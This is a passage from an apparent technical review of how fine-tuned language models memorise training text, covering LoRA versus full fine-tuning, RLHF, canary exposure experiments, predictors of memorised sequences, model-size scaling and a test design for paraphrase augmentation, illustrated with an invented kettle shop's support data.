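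Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) explain in *How LoRA Remembers?* why average loss is a poor guide to verbatim memorisation. Greedy decoding always chooses the correct token if its probability is above 0.5, since no other token can then be more probable. Suppose the kettle model gives every token of a 24-token reply a probability of 0.6. Its average loss is 0.51, but it recites the reply perfectly. If it instead gives 23 tokens a probability of 0.99 and one token 0.1, the average loss is only 0.11, but greedy decoding will probably go wrong at that token and may never return to the original wording. Xu and colleagues found many cases in which the average loss was close to zero but the model got almost no tokens right when it generated freely.

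A more recent experiment appears to show near-total recall after one epoch. In *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, Suslov (2026) fully fine-tuned the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 on questions about 1,000 invented people. The model answered 93% of a sample of 384 training questions exactly as in training after one epoch, and 100% after five. Most of those questions needed only "Yes" or "No", but after one epoch the model also correctly answered 109 of the 119 that asked for one to three facts about each person.

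However, the 155,844 questions in one epoch covered the same facts in many combinations, so each fact appeared in about 36 written answers per epoch. The result therefore shows what a very small model can store after dozens of exposures to each fact. Schwarzschild and colleagues also needed repeated training to recover their canaries.

Later work confirms that memorisation starts early, but does not show that a model can usually recite a full response after one exposure. Counting exposures is more useful than counting epochs, because a response paired with several prompts appears several times in each epoch.

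Howard and Whitaker also guessed, but did not test, that paraphrasing might do little to prevent overfitting, because the model would extract the same information from either wording.

### LoRA and head-only tuning compared with full fine-tuning

LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices. For a weight matrix W, the tuned model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

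where B has r columns and A has r rows. The number r is called the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 16 trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. This seems to leave less room for memorising text, and one set of experiments reports almost no memorisation at all.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters on scientific papers for ten epochs. They compared full fine-tuning, LoRA at rank 16 and "head-only" tuning, which in their version trained the output layer and the last two transformer layers. They had each model generate 1,000 texts from only a start marker, and used a plagiarism detector to compare them with the training data. When each paper appeared 20 times in the data, the detector flagged more than half of the texts from the smallest fully fine-tuned model as paraphrases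 of training text. For LoRA and head-only tuning, the rates stayed close to zero at every model size and level of repetition.

The low rates depend heavily on this test. A model writing without a prompt may never produce a particular training response, even if it would recite it after the matching prompt. Wang and Li point out that a 2022 study by Mireshghallah and colleagues, which used membership inference and exposure, found the most memorisation in head-only tuning. Both results can be true, because a model may rank a training text very highly without ever writing it unprompted.

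Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, shows that a small LoRA adapter can store a text verbatim. He fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 3,000 short reports of drug side effects from a medical dataset called PHEE. In one test, he repeated a single report 16 or 32 times in the data, then prompted the model with the first half of that report. The adapter had rank 1 and changed only one type of matrix, so it had just 262,144 trainable weights. With 16 copies, the model completed all 26 remaining tokens at a temperature of 0.1, where sampling is close to greedy decoding, but matched only 6 in a row at temperatures of 0.5 and 1. With 32 copies, it completed the report at all three temperatures. Savine gives one output per setting for a single text, so the test shows that recitation is possible but not how common it is.

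Savine also tested membership inference on the whole dataset, measuring success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training example above a random unseen one. Random guessing scores 0.5. At rank 1, the AUC was 0.68 when he adapted only the query matrices of the attention layers and 0.80 when he adapted only the value matrices. At rank 4, the figures were 0.72 and 0.83. Choosing value over query matrices therefore raised the AUC more than increasing the rank from 1 to 4 did. When he adapted all four types of attention matrix, the AUC rose with rank up to about 50 and then levelled off.

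Rank matters much more when the aim is to store as much text as possible. Xu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models to return the right number for each name in an artificial phone book. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the share of numbers that each model reproduced exactly was:

| LoRA rank | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 3.9% | 18.7% | 28.0% | 37.8% | 47.0% | 59.3% |
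| Qwen3 8B | 2.3% | 17.4% | 37.5% | 55.5% | 84.8% | 99.5% | 100% |

These models had to memorise the phone numbers to predict them, because a number can't be worked out from a name. A support model can lower its loss partly by learning the shop's policy, so it should memorise less. But the results show that LoRA can produce verbatim memorisation at ordinary ranks. At rank 16, Wang and Li's standard setting, Qwen3 stored 85% of the numbers.

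Another problem with Wang and Li's comparison is that they report a single learning rate, 0.0002, for all three methods, but LoRA generally needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) puts the best rate for LoRA at roughly ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and found on one task that full fine-tuning behaved like LoRA run at about eight times the rate. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which is about classifying unsafe prompts, validation accuracy peaked at 0.00005 for LoRA and 0.000005 for full fine-tuning. At equal rates, full fine-tuning therefore changes the model's behaviour much more, which may explain some of the extra memorisation that Wang and Li found.

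A fairer comparison would tune the rate for each method and check that both models had learned the task equally well. Wang and Li measured task performance, and on scientific writing LoRA came close to full fine-tuning, but on medical dialogue GPT-2 hardly improved under any method. Its ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, went from 0.208 before training to 0.213 with LoRA and 0.214 with full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. The medical results are therefore little evidence of whether LoRA learns as well while memorising less.

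LoRA probably does reduce memorisation compared with full fine-tuning at the same learning rate and number of exposures. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that full fine-tuning fits instruction data more closely, while LoRA keeps the model's token probabilities nearer to those of the original. Someone who uses LoRA should still run the extraction test with the real training prompts.

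### Memorisation in later stages of training

Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with training on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate reward model to predict which outputs people prefer. The language model then generates outputs, and reinforcement learning adjusts it so that its outputs score higher on the reward model.

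*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* compares these stages using Gemini Nano-1, a 1.8-billion-parameter Google model. Its main test set is about 3,500 Python programs that the larger Gemini Ultra wrote for a fictitious cryptography library, so that Nano-1 could not have seen them in pretraining. The model had to fill in a missing piece of each program. An example counted as memorised if the model reproduced the missing piece near-verbatim and a control model that had not trained on these programs did not.

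| Use of the examples in training | Share memorised |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6% |
| Training data for the reward model | 0.9% |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | Under 0.5% |
| Direct preference training, Gemma 2B | 18.2% |
| Direct preference training, Gemma 7B | 19.5% |

The differences make sense given what each method trains the model to do. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens in the training response. In RLHF, the language model never trains on the reward model's examples. It receives only a score for what it writes, which carries little information about any particular text. Direct preference training removes the reward model and trains the language model on the preferred and rejected responses. The version in the table, identity preference optimisation, has rates close to those of supervised fine-tuning.

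Another supervised run, with the same 18 epochs and range of learning rates, memorised 319 of the programs, or about 9%, so the 17.6% is not a stable property of the model. After reinforcement learning, the model from this run still reproduced 43% to 47% of the 319. According to the paper's abstract, most memorised examples survive this stage, but slightly under half of these programs did.

Whether memorised text survived reinforcement learning depended more clearly on the training settings in a second test, which used 100 invented file paths containing people's names. Each path appeared in about 15 examples. After supervised fine-tuning, the model wrote the expected path in 54.8% of cases. After reinforcement learning, the rate was still 54.8% with a strong penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, but 12.6% with a weak one. The weak penalty also cut the model's score on a single-line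 code completion benchmark from 51% to 22%. Reinforcement learning is therefore not a reliable way to remove what a model memorised during supervised fine-tuning.

### Why the rates are not comparable

Each of these studies answers a slightly different question, as the table shows.

| Study | What the model receives | What it must produce | Decoding | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and Al Moubayed | 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training example | The next 20 tokens | Greedy | Exact match |
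| *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* | The code around a gap | Up to 64 tokens of the missing code | Greedy | Near match that the control model does not produce |
| Suslov | A full training question | The whole answer | Greedy | Exact match |
| Savine's repeated report | The first half of the report | The second half | Sampling at three temperatures | Longest shared run of tokens |
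| Wang and Li | A start marker | Text close to any training document | Sampling | Verdict of a plagiarism detector |

Slack and Al Moubayed use 20-token suffixes, while Cooper, Lemley and colleagues use 50-token suffixes for pretraining data. The shorter suffixes give the model fewer chances to make a mistake, but Slack and Al Moubayed's prefixes are also shorter, so the model has less context for identifying the text.

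Decoding settings alone can determine whether a model recites a training example. Savine's model, trained on 16 copies of the report, recited it at a temperature of 0.1 but not at 0.5, with the same weights.

The datasets differ just as much. A model can't guess a ten-digit ID, so an exact match almost certainly means it memorised the number, whereas a competent model may write a common line of code without having seen that program. The shop can't tell whether its own rate is high by comparing it with 17.6% or 93%, but it can compare its checkpoints with each other if it keeps the prompts, decoding and matching rule the same.

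## Which training examples are memorised, and why

A model is most likely to memorise a response that contains information it can't work out from the prompt, especially if the response appears often in training. If the model can work out the response from the prompt, it doesn't need to store it, and hundreds of repetitions may cause almost no memorisation. Among ordinary texts, models tend to memorise the fairly predictable ones first, because they contain less information to store.

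### What the model cannot work out from the prompt

Suppose every training response ends in a random four-digit code. If the prompt also contains the code, a model that has learned to copy gives each digit a probability near 1, and its loss on the code is close to zero even for examples it has never seen. If the prompt leaves the code out, the best general strategy is to give every digit a probability of 1/10. The loss on the code, measured in bits, is then

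$$-\log_2\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^4 = 4\log_2 10 \approx 13.29$$

and the model can go lower only by storing which code belongs to which example. Repetition therefore has very different effects in the two cases. Once the model copies reliably, there is almost no loss left on the code, so further repetitions barely change the weights. Without the code in the prompt, every repetition pushes the model towards memorising it.

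Schwarzschild and colleagues showed this contrast in Qwen3-1.7B with their email-rewriting experiment, then repeated the experiment on tasks where fine-tuning also improves useful performance. In Banking77, the model labels bank customers' queries by intent. In TAT-QA, it answers questions about financial tables. The researchers added a four-digit request reference to some examples. The model always had to include the reference in its response, whether the training prompt showed it or had "[redacted]" in its place. These canary examples replaced ordinary ones, so the length of training stayed the same.

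The table gives the median exposure when the test prompt hid the code. A code the model was not trained on typically scores about 1, and the maximum is 13.29.

| Model and task | Code redacted in training | Code visible in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Banking77 | 3.95 after 4 appearances, 8.90 after 8, 13.29 after 16 | 0.99 after 4 appearances, 1.18 after 64 |
| Qwen3-14B, TAT-QA | 1.07 after 4 appearances, 2.46 after 16, 13.29 after 32 | 0.87 after 512 appearances |

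In the run with 512 appearances, the 32 canaries made up 62% of the training data. Qwen3-14B copied every visible reference, including substitutes it had not trained on, but showed no sign of having memorised the originals. Both models in the table have more than 8 billion parameters, but the email experiments found the same pattern in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion. After 64 appearances, models of all four sizes recalled every redacted code and none of the visible ones.

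A support reply usually mixes information shared by many replies with details specific to one. The kettle shop's 14-day limit isn't in the customer's message, but it helps the model predict many replies, so the model can learn it as a general rule. The delivery day of one customer's parcel helps predict only that reply. Wording can also be specific to one reply. A message about a cracked lid doesn't determine whether the reply opens with "Sorry about the lid!" or "Oh no, that shouldn't happen!", so unless the shop always opens the same way, a model that reliably reproduces the original opening must have stored something about that example. This point about wording is an inference, because the canary experiments tested codes, not free wording.

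The same reasoning suggests that a model will store little of what appears only in its prompts, since it never has to produce that text. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested this with German hospital records. They used LoRA to train Llama 3.2 1B to write follow-up plans from discharge summaries, with personal names in the summaries but not in the plans. They then gave the untuned and tuned models the 50 tokens before each name, and greedy decoding recovered one name from each. When they also supplied the name's first letter, the untuned model gave 25 correct completions and the tuned model gave 91, but these covered only 15 different names for each model.

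This does not guarantee privacy, because the tuned model gave the names higher probabilities than the base model did. Part of that increase may reflect greater familiarity with German medical records. Repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced each name. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the learning rate was about ten times higher.

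### Clues that the model cannot read

A prompt may contain the answer in a form the model can't use. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this by disguising the codes. One version wrote the code as 14 binary digits. Another used fruit names, where the first fruit stood for the first digit and each later fruit for the last digit of the sum of two neighbouring digits. Both versions specify the code completely, but Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B could not decode either before fine-tuning.

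With 16 or more appearances and the clue hidden at test time, median exposure for these two models was between the results for visible and redacted codes. That figure understates how much they had memorised. After 64 appearances, both models wrote the right code for all 64 training clues when shown the clues. Given 256 new codes in the same disguise, they solved none of the binary ones and only four or five of the fruit ones. They had learned part of the rule, since they got the first digit right at least 220 times out of 256. But they got the last digit right only 26 to 45 times, compared with about 26 expected from guessing. For the rest of the code, the models seem to have relied largely on remembered pairs of clue and answer.

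Another experiment varied the difficulty by degrees, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also accepts images, reading longer codes from screenshots. Reversing blocks of characters in the displayed code left median exposure between 1.2 and 1.9 after four appearances. Shifting each character by four places raised it to 3.05. Doing both raised it as high as 8.76, and redacting the code raised it to 14.29, the maximum for that test.

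Whether an example is memorised therefore depends on what the model can work out, which may differ from what a person can. If a customer's message includes the product number KT-4417 and the reply mentions a blue kettle, an employee can look up the colour. The model can learn the connection as a useful fact if the number appears in many examples, but if it appears in only one, the model has no more basis for predicting the colour than for predicting a redacted code.

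### Repetition, timing and the other examples

When the prompt does not supply the secret, more appearances lead to more memorisation, but the number needed varies by model. GPT-OSS-20B reached the maximum median exposure by 16 appearances and Qwen3-14B by 32. The change can be abrupt. Qwen3-14B had an exposure of 2.46 at 16 appearances, which puts the typical code at about rank 1,800 out of 10,000. At 32 appearances, the typical code ranked first.

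The kettle shop can't derive a safe limit from these numbers, because ordinary text is much easier to guess than random digits. Slack and Al Moubayed tuned models of 2.8 to 8 billion parameters for at most eight epochs, after which the models could complete 12% to 18% of their training examples on average. A sentence that recurs across replies also appears far more than once per epoch.

Examples seen late in training also tend to be memorised more strongly than those seen early. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on emails that each appeared eight times, all in either the first or the last fifth of training. Median exposure was 3.26 for the early emails and 6.80 for the late ones. On TAT-QA, moving 16 appearances from the first quarter of training to the last raised exposure for 87 of 96 canaries, with a median gain of 3.12. One likely reason is that later updates partly overwrite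 what the model stored earlier.

Those experiments used a constant learning rate. Many training recipes instead use cosine decay, which lowers the rate along a smooth curve to almost nothing by the end. With eight appearances on Banking77, this reversed the pattern in GPT-OSS-20B:

| Learning rate | First fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
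| Cosine decay | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

Under cosine decay, the model saw the late canaries when its updates were too small for it to memorise them. This fits Howard and Whitaker's earlier observation that a model remembered questions better if it first saw them at a high learning rate. The shape of the schedule may not explain the whole difference, because the cosine runs started at twice the constant rate. Timing should matter less in ordinary fine-tuning over several epochs, where every response appears once per epoch. It matters more in a single pass, or when someone adds a batch of new examples at the end.

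A canary's exposure can change even when the number of times it appears stays the same. On Banking77, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.95 when all the others appeared four times, but 13.29 when the others appeared up to 64 times. The second setup contained 1,856 canary examples in total instead of 256, so the cause could be the greater repetition of the other canaries or the larger total.

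A separate test with Qwen3-4B kept the total fixed and used two groups of 64 canaries, with each canary appearing eight times. The researchers moved only the second group, leaving the first in place with its last appearances about 95% of the way through training. When the second group finished before the first instead of after it, exposure rose for 86% of the canaries in the first group, with a median gain of 4.77. Without the second group, the first group's exposure was between its levels in those two arrangements. Earlier canaries may therefore have helped the model memorise later ones, later canaries may have interfered with earlier ones, or both.

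Familiarity with the format doesn't seem to be enough to raise exposure. In a single run, the researchers replaced the repeated second group with 512 different canaries that appeared once each. Median exposure in the first group was then 1.16, compared with 1.91 with no second group and 7.21 with the repeated one. Whatever the cause, the chance that a model memorises one reply depends partly on what else is in the dataset.

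### Predicting which ordinary texts a model will memorise

Canaries isolate causes, but secrets in real datasets aren't neatly separated from the other text. Borkar and colleagues asked whether measurements of the base model alone could predict which ordinary texts it would memorise during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B on six kinds of text. Each run was one epoch over a million 128-token sequences. They counted a sequence as memorised if, given the sequence's first 50 tokens, the tuned model reproduced the next 50 exactly and the base model did not.

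For every sequence, they measured three things before fine-tuning:

- how well a standard compression program, zlib, could shrink the text
- how surprising the base model found the text, and how evenly the surprise was spread over its tokens
- how strongly the base model would respond to training on it, judged by the size of the gradient and by how far the loss fell after one update on that sequence alone.

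They then trained a classifier on the results of one fine-tuning run. The table shows how well it predicts memorisation in Pythia 1.4B. An AUC of 0.5 would be no better than chance.

| Training text | Share memorised | AUC, compression only | AUC, all measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (FineWeb) | 0.015% | 0.62 | 0.997 |
| Books (PG-19) | 0.053% | 0.60 | 0.999 |
| Mathematics (OpenWebMath) | 0.31% | 0.74 | 0.983 |
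| Code (The Stack) | 2.56% | 0.63 | 0.944 |
| Chatbot conversations (WildChat) | 4.09% | 0.78 | 0.900 |
| Company emails (Enron) | 4.59% | 0.66 | 0.985 |

When memorisation is rare in a dataset, most flagged sequences can be false alarms even if the AUC is high. In a second sample of web pages, the 1% of sequences with the highest predicted risk included 94.6% of those that Pythia memorised, but fewer than 1% of the flagged sequences were memorised. For chatbot conversations, 28% of the flagged sequences were memorised, but these made up only 7% of all memorised conversation sequences. Someone could use the ranking to decide which examples to inspect or remove before training, but would need to check far more conversations than web pages to find most of the sequences likely to be memorised.

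The AUC figures in the table come from data without duplicates or near-duplicates. When duplicates are left in, repetition is the best single predictor of memorisation in chat data. Compression and the number of copies alone gave an AUC of 0.96 for conversations, compared with 0.79 for the measures of surprise.

Which sequences a model memorises is also fairly stable from one run to the next. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after fine-tuning on web text, Pythia 1.4B memorised 96% of the sequences that Pythia 1B did. Repeated runs of the same model also shared a core of memorised sequences. But Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 had no memorised sequences in common, even though they trained on the same data. Each model assigned relatively low probability to the sequences that the others had memorised. Tokenisation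 may explain part of the difference, since 50 tokens cover a different stretch of text in each model.

A list of memorised examples from one model family is therefore of little use for another. The classifier transfers better because it measures each text with the base model that is about to be tuned. Its average AUC was 0.92 when it was trained on one family and applied to another, compared with 0.96 within the same family.

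### Why predictable text comes first

On average, the base model predicted the memorised sequences better than the others. This seems to contradict the canary results, in which models memorised random digits, but estimating how much the model has to store can reconcile the two findings.

A redacted four-digit code takes about 13 bits to specify. In the experiments of Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, a fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B had a perplexity of 17.7 on unseen web text, which is equivalent to choosing among 17.7 equally likely tokens, or 4.1 bits per token. A 50-token continuation therefore contains about 207 unpredictable bits on average, as many as 15 codes. If the loss per token is below 0.1, the whole continuation contains at most 7 bits. This is only a rough guide, because greedy decoding outputs the top-ranked token even when the model is not certain of it. Still, it shows why a model can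 learn a short random code after some repetition but fail to reproduce most web pages it has seen once.

By this reasoning, the kettle shop's riskiest replies are more likely to combine standard wording with one or two arbitrary details, such as "We've posted your new lid and it should arrive on Tuesday", than to be the most unusual ones. The model can learn the standard wording from similar replies, so it only has to memorise the day.

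Borkar and colleagues divided sequences into four groups to study what makes a sequence easy to memorise, although their introduction describes three routes to memorisation. The first group contains sequences whose loss under the base model is already below 0.1 per token. They divided the remaining sequences by how much one update on a sequence reduced its loss, compared with others of similar starting loss. The quarter with the largest drops is the fast group, the quarter with the smallest is the slow group, and the rest are moderate.

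If the speed of learning made no difference, about a quarter of the memorised sequences would come from the fast group. In code, mathematics, web pages and books, the fast group accounted for 39% to 78% of them, depending on the model, and the slow group for at most 10%. In chatbot conversations, however, the fast group accounted for 25% to 28% and the slow group for 21% to 26%, which is close to chance. These conversations are the dataset most like the kettle shop's, and for them, how quickly the base model learns a sequence helps very little in predicting memorisation once the sequence's starting loss is known.

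Repeated wording predicts memorisation much better in that case. Borkar and colleagues matched each memorised sequence with unmemorised ones that had nearly the same starting loss and the same drop after one update. They counted how often the 8-token phrases in each continuation occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. Among moderate sequences in the conversations, the median total was about 5,100 for memorised sequences and 105 for the others. A 50-token continuation contains 43 such phrases, so these totals average about 119 occurrences per phrase for memorised sequences and between two and three for the others.

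The emails were an exception for Pythia, since the sequences it had not memorised contained even more repeated 8-token phrases than the memorised ones. Headers and legal disclaimers are so common in company email that short matches are little help in characterising a message. When the researchers counted 32-token phrases instead, the memorised sequences again had more repetition.

Text that overlaps with the pretraining data is easier to learn. Borkar and colleagues searched the Pile, the public dataset used to pretrain Pythia, for the same kind of 8-token phrases. In code, the median total number of matches was 97,500 for sequences with a low starting loss, 637 for the fast group and 114 for the slow group. Pretraining thus affects how much a model still has to learn, while repetition in the fine-tuning data affects whether it then memorises the text exactly.

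All of these results come from one epoch of ordinary language modelling, with the loss computed on all the text. Training did not treat prompts and responses in the conversations separately, so the figures don't measure how often a model would recite a reply to a customer. The rates would probably be higher after several epochs. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues reported 0.17% for Pythia 1.4B after four epochs on web text, more than ten times the one-epoch rate in the table, although they also used longer sequences.

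### How memorisation grows with model size

Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on three of the datasets. The share of sequences memorised, m, followed a power law in the number of parameters, N:

$$m \propto N^b \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{m(10N)}{m(N)} = 10^b$$

The exponent b was 0.39 for conversations, 0.43 for code and 0.83 for web pages. A model ten times larger would therefore memorise about 2.5 times as many conversations, 2.7 times as much code and 6.8 times as many web pages. These estimates are imprecise because they are based on only five model sizes. The 95% confidence intervals for the multipliers are 1.4 to 4.3 for conversations, 1.4 to 5.2 for code and 5.5 to 8.3 for web pages.

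Qwen2.5 1.5B memorised 0.034% of the web pages and 4.6% of the conversations. For a model ten times the size, the power law gives about 0.23% and 11%, so the rate for web pages would grow nearly sevenfold but remain small. A model a tenth of the size would memorise about 40% as many conversations, so choosing a smaller model reduces memorisation without eliminating it.

Results from Slack and Al Moubayed suggest similar growth for datasets of up to 5,000 examples. The average memorisation rate rose from 12.2% for Pythia 2.8B to 21.8% for Pythia 12B, which gives a scaling exponent of about 0.40 with model size.

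Model size may affect memorisation less than the Qwen2.5 results suggest, because Borkar and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model. When Schwarzschild and colleagues chose rates by performance on held-out emails, the rate for Qwen3-14B was one eighth of the rate for Qwen3-4B. A large model trained at a rate better suited to a small one could memorise more.

Larger models memorise most of what smaller ones do, and more. Borkar and colleagues found that the largest Qwen2.5 model had memorised 93% to 95% of the sequences that the smallest had.

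### Does the type of task matter?

An earlier explanation was that memorisation depends on the task. In 2023, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base separately for several tasks and measured how often training text appeared in the output. As well as the rise for news summarisation, they found an increase for medical dialogue, from 1.6% before fine-tuning to 8.3% after it. The rate barely changed for question answering (0.08% to 0.15%) or for classifying film reviews as positive or negative (0.78% to 0.80%). More training increased the rate for dialogue, from 1.6% after one epoch to 8.3% after ten, but made no difference for classification.

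The fine-tuning task also affected memorisation. Zeng and colleagues trained two models on the same clothing reviews, one to summarise them and one to classify them, and the summarising model reproduced more of its training text. They suggested that memorisation depends on how much of the input a task requires. A few words can reveal whether a review is positive, but a summary has to reflect the whole text. Consistent with this, the models' attention was spread widely over the input in summarisation and dialogue but concentrated on a few words in the other tasks.

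The canary results suggest instead that memorisation depends on how much of the response the input does not determine. A model can produce a summary from its article without storing much, whereas a doctor's answer adds advice that is not in the patient's message. If this were the main cause, dialogue models should recite more of their responses than summarisation models. But Zeng and colleagues found a larger rise in summarisation, 8.4 percentage points compared with 6.7 in dialogue.

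This is weak evidence against the mechanism, because the study looked for text from the inputs, not the responses, and counted rewordings as well as exact matches. Exact matches rose by only 0.65 points for summarisation and fell by 0.01 points for dialogue. Almost all the increase came from looser matches, which a model could produce by becoming better at writing about news or symptoms. Zeng and colleagues compared the tuned models with untuned ones, but ruling this out would require a comparison with unseen inputs.

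The differences between tasks are much smaller with exact matching. Zeng and colleagues found that the rate for summarisation was about 150 times the rate for question answering, while Slack and Al Moubayed found that it was only 1.3 times as high for Pythia 2.8B. Instruction following had the highest rate in the latter results. The canary mechanism would suggest this, because free-form answers add more to their prompts than summaries do. But these rates also include text from the inputs, so they can't settle the question either.

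Slack and Al Moubayed also sorted short phrases by subject. Their models memorised medical phrases, questions and lists of names most often, and financial, news and review phrases least often. They attribute this to repeated templates, which fits the predictor study's findings on repeated phrases. The effects of task and text are hard to separate, however, because both of their summarisation datasets consist of news. The kettle shop can judge its risk better from how often a phrase recurs and how much each reply adds to its prompt than from whether the task counts as dialogue or question answering.

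## How to set up a fair test of augmentation

If a model recites fewer of its training responses after someone adds paraphrases, the cause may be the varied wording, training on each original fewer times, or a change in the length of the run. To separate these explanations, the tester has to train several models that differ in the number of updates and in the number of exposures (here, the number of times a model trains on a given response, not the canary score).

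### Five training runs

Suppose the kettle shop has 500 original pairs, and a larger model writes four paraphrases of each, rewording both the prompt and the response. The enlarged set then contains 2,500 pairs. With a batch size of one, each update uses one pair.

| Training data | Epochs | Updates | Exposures to each original | Exposures to its paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5 | 2,500 | 5 | 0 |
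| Enlarged set | 5 | 12,500 | 5 | 20 |
| Enlarged set | 1 | 2,500 | 1 | 4 |
| Originals | 1 | 500 | 1 | 0 |
| Paraphrases only | 1 | 2,000 | 0 | 4 |

If the shop reworded only the prompts, the added pairs would count as further exposures to the original responses.

Every run should start from the untuned model and have its own learning-rate schedule, as in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026). A checkpoint saved after the first of five epochs is not a substitute for a one-epoch run, because the learning rate is usually still high at that point.

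### Which comparison answers which question

| Question | Runs to compare | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| For the same number of updates, do paraphrases lead to less recitation than repetition? | Originals for 5 epochs, enlarged set for 1 | Exposures to each original |
| Do paraphrases change recitation when exposures to the originals stay the same? | Originals for 1 epoch, enlarged set for 1 (or both for 5) | Number of updates |
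| How much recitation comes from repeating the originals? | Originals for 1 epoch, originals for 5 | Number of updates |
| Can the model reproduce originals after training only on paraphrases? | Paraphrases only, untuned model | Familiarity with the shop's style |

Suppose the model trained on the originals for five epochs recites 60 of the 500 responses, and the model trained on the enlarged set for one epoch recites 30. (All the shop's results here are invented.) The drop could come from the paraphrases or from cutting the exposures to each original from five to one. If a model trained on the originals for one epoch recites only 20, the cut in exposures is enough to explain the drop. If it recites 45, the paraphrases probably helped.

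Even in the first case, the paraphrases could be useful. A model may not learn the task in 500 updates, and paraphrases let the shop train for 2,500 without repeating any response. The shop can only tell whether they help by measuring performance on new prompts as well as recitation.

People often enlarge the dataset but keep the number of epochs the same, which multiplies the number of updates. Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024) showed that this can be misleading in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*. They trained BERT, an older model, to classify short texts using as few as 10 or 20 examples. Earlier studies had reported that word substitution and paraphrasing improved accuracy, but the benefit largely disappeared once the baseline without augmentation had enough training. One of their controls duplicated the original examples. With 20 examples, it averaged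 57.6 over five tasks, compared with 56.6 for the baseline and 56.0 to 57.8 for the older augmentation methods. Adding real new examples raised the score to 70.7.

The shop could also use that last control. The one-epoch run on the enlarged set has 2,000 more updates than the one on the originals, and those extra updates might overwrite memorised text whatever examples they use. If the shop has 2,000 other real replies, it can train a sixth model on those plus the 500 originals. Any difference between this model and the one trained on the enlarged set can't come from the number of updates.

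Two runs that show the model each original equally often can still differ in the spacing between appearances. Over five epochs, appearances of the same original are about 500 updates apart on average when the model trains on the originals, but 2,500 apart when it trains on the enlarged set. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that spacing can affect memorisation. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, canaries that appeared twice had higher median exposure scores when the appearances were 125 updates apart than when they were 16 apart. The wider spacing put the first appearance earlier in training, when the learning rate was higher, which may explain some of the difference.

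Making the comparison within one training run takes less compute and avoids several of these problems. The shop picks half of the originals (250) at random, adds paraphrases of those only, and compares how often the model recites originals from each half. Both halves share the same updates, schedule and random seed. The pretraining study *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) uses this kind of design to measure the effect of repetition, with 12 groups of book excerpts that appear between 1 and 128 times. It balances the groups by how predictable the excerpts were beforehand, and it would be sensible for the shop to do the same. The design's weakness is that paraphrases of one half might affect memorisation of the other.

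### What the paraphrases-only run is for

A model that trains only on paraphrases may still learn something about the wording of the originals. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of the exact text from that of close variants by training models on one, the other, both or neither. The shop's one-epoch runs cover the first three combinations, and the untuned model roughly stands in for the fourth.

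Their results show why the control is necessary. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on news articles and used a membership inference test with a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. When the training data contained near-duplicates of an article but not the article itself, the test wrongly identified the article as training data 99.7% of the time. Paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the article had a much smaller effect, producing 10% false positives at a nominal rate of 5%. These tests detect small rises in probability, so the shop should expect far less actual recitation. But if the shop's paraphrases keep long phrases from the originals, some apparent memorisation of an original may come from the paraphrases.

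### Matching against the added examples

A model trained on paraphrases may reproduce those instead of the original responses, so the shop should compare each output with all five versions of the response. Suppose the model trained for one epoch on the enlarged set reproduces the original response for 30 of the 500 prompts and a paraphrase for another 24. It then reproduces training text for 54 prompts, only slightly fewer than the 60 for the model trained for five epochs on the originals.

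The shop has to apply the same rule to every model, because an accidental match is more likely with five possible targets than with one. It should also test the 2,000 reworded training prompts, since the model may recite a paraphrase only when given the prompt it was paired with. If the responses contain private details, the number of distinct responses recited matters as well as the rate. A model that recites 6% of 2,500 responses could leak 150 texts, compared with 60 for a model that recites 12% of 500.

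### Held-out prompts at two distances

The shop needs two sets of test prompts. The first contains new rewordings of training prompts, such as "My new kettle came with a crack in the lid, what now?" The original answers are still correct for these prompts, so this set measures whether the model handles different wording. The second contains new tasks, including some where repeating a training answer would be wrong, such as the lid that cracked after three months. For both sets, the shop should check whether the reply is correct, not how closely it resembles a reference answer.

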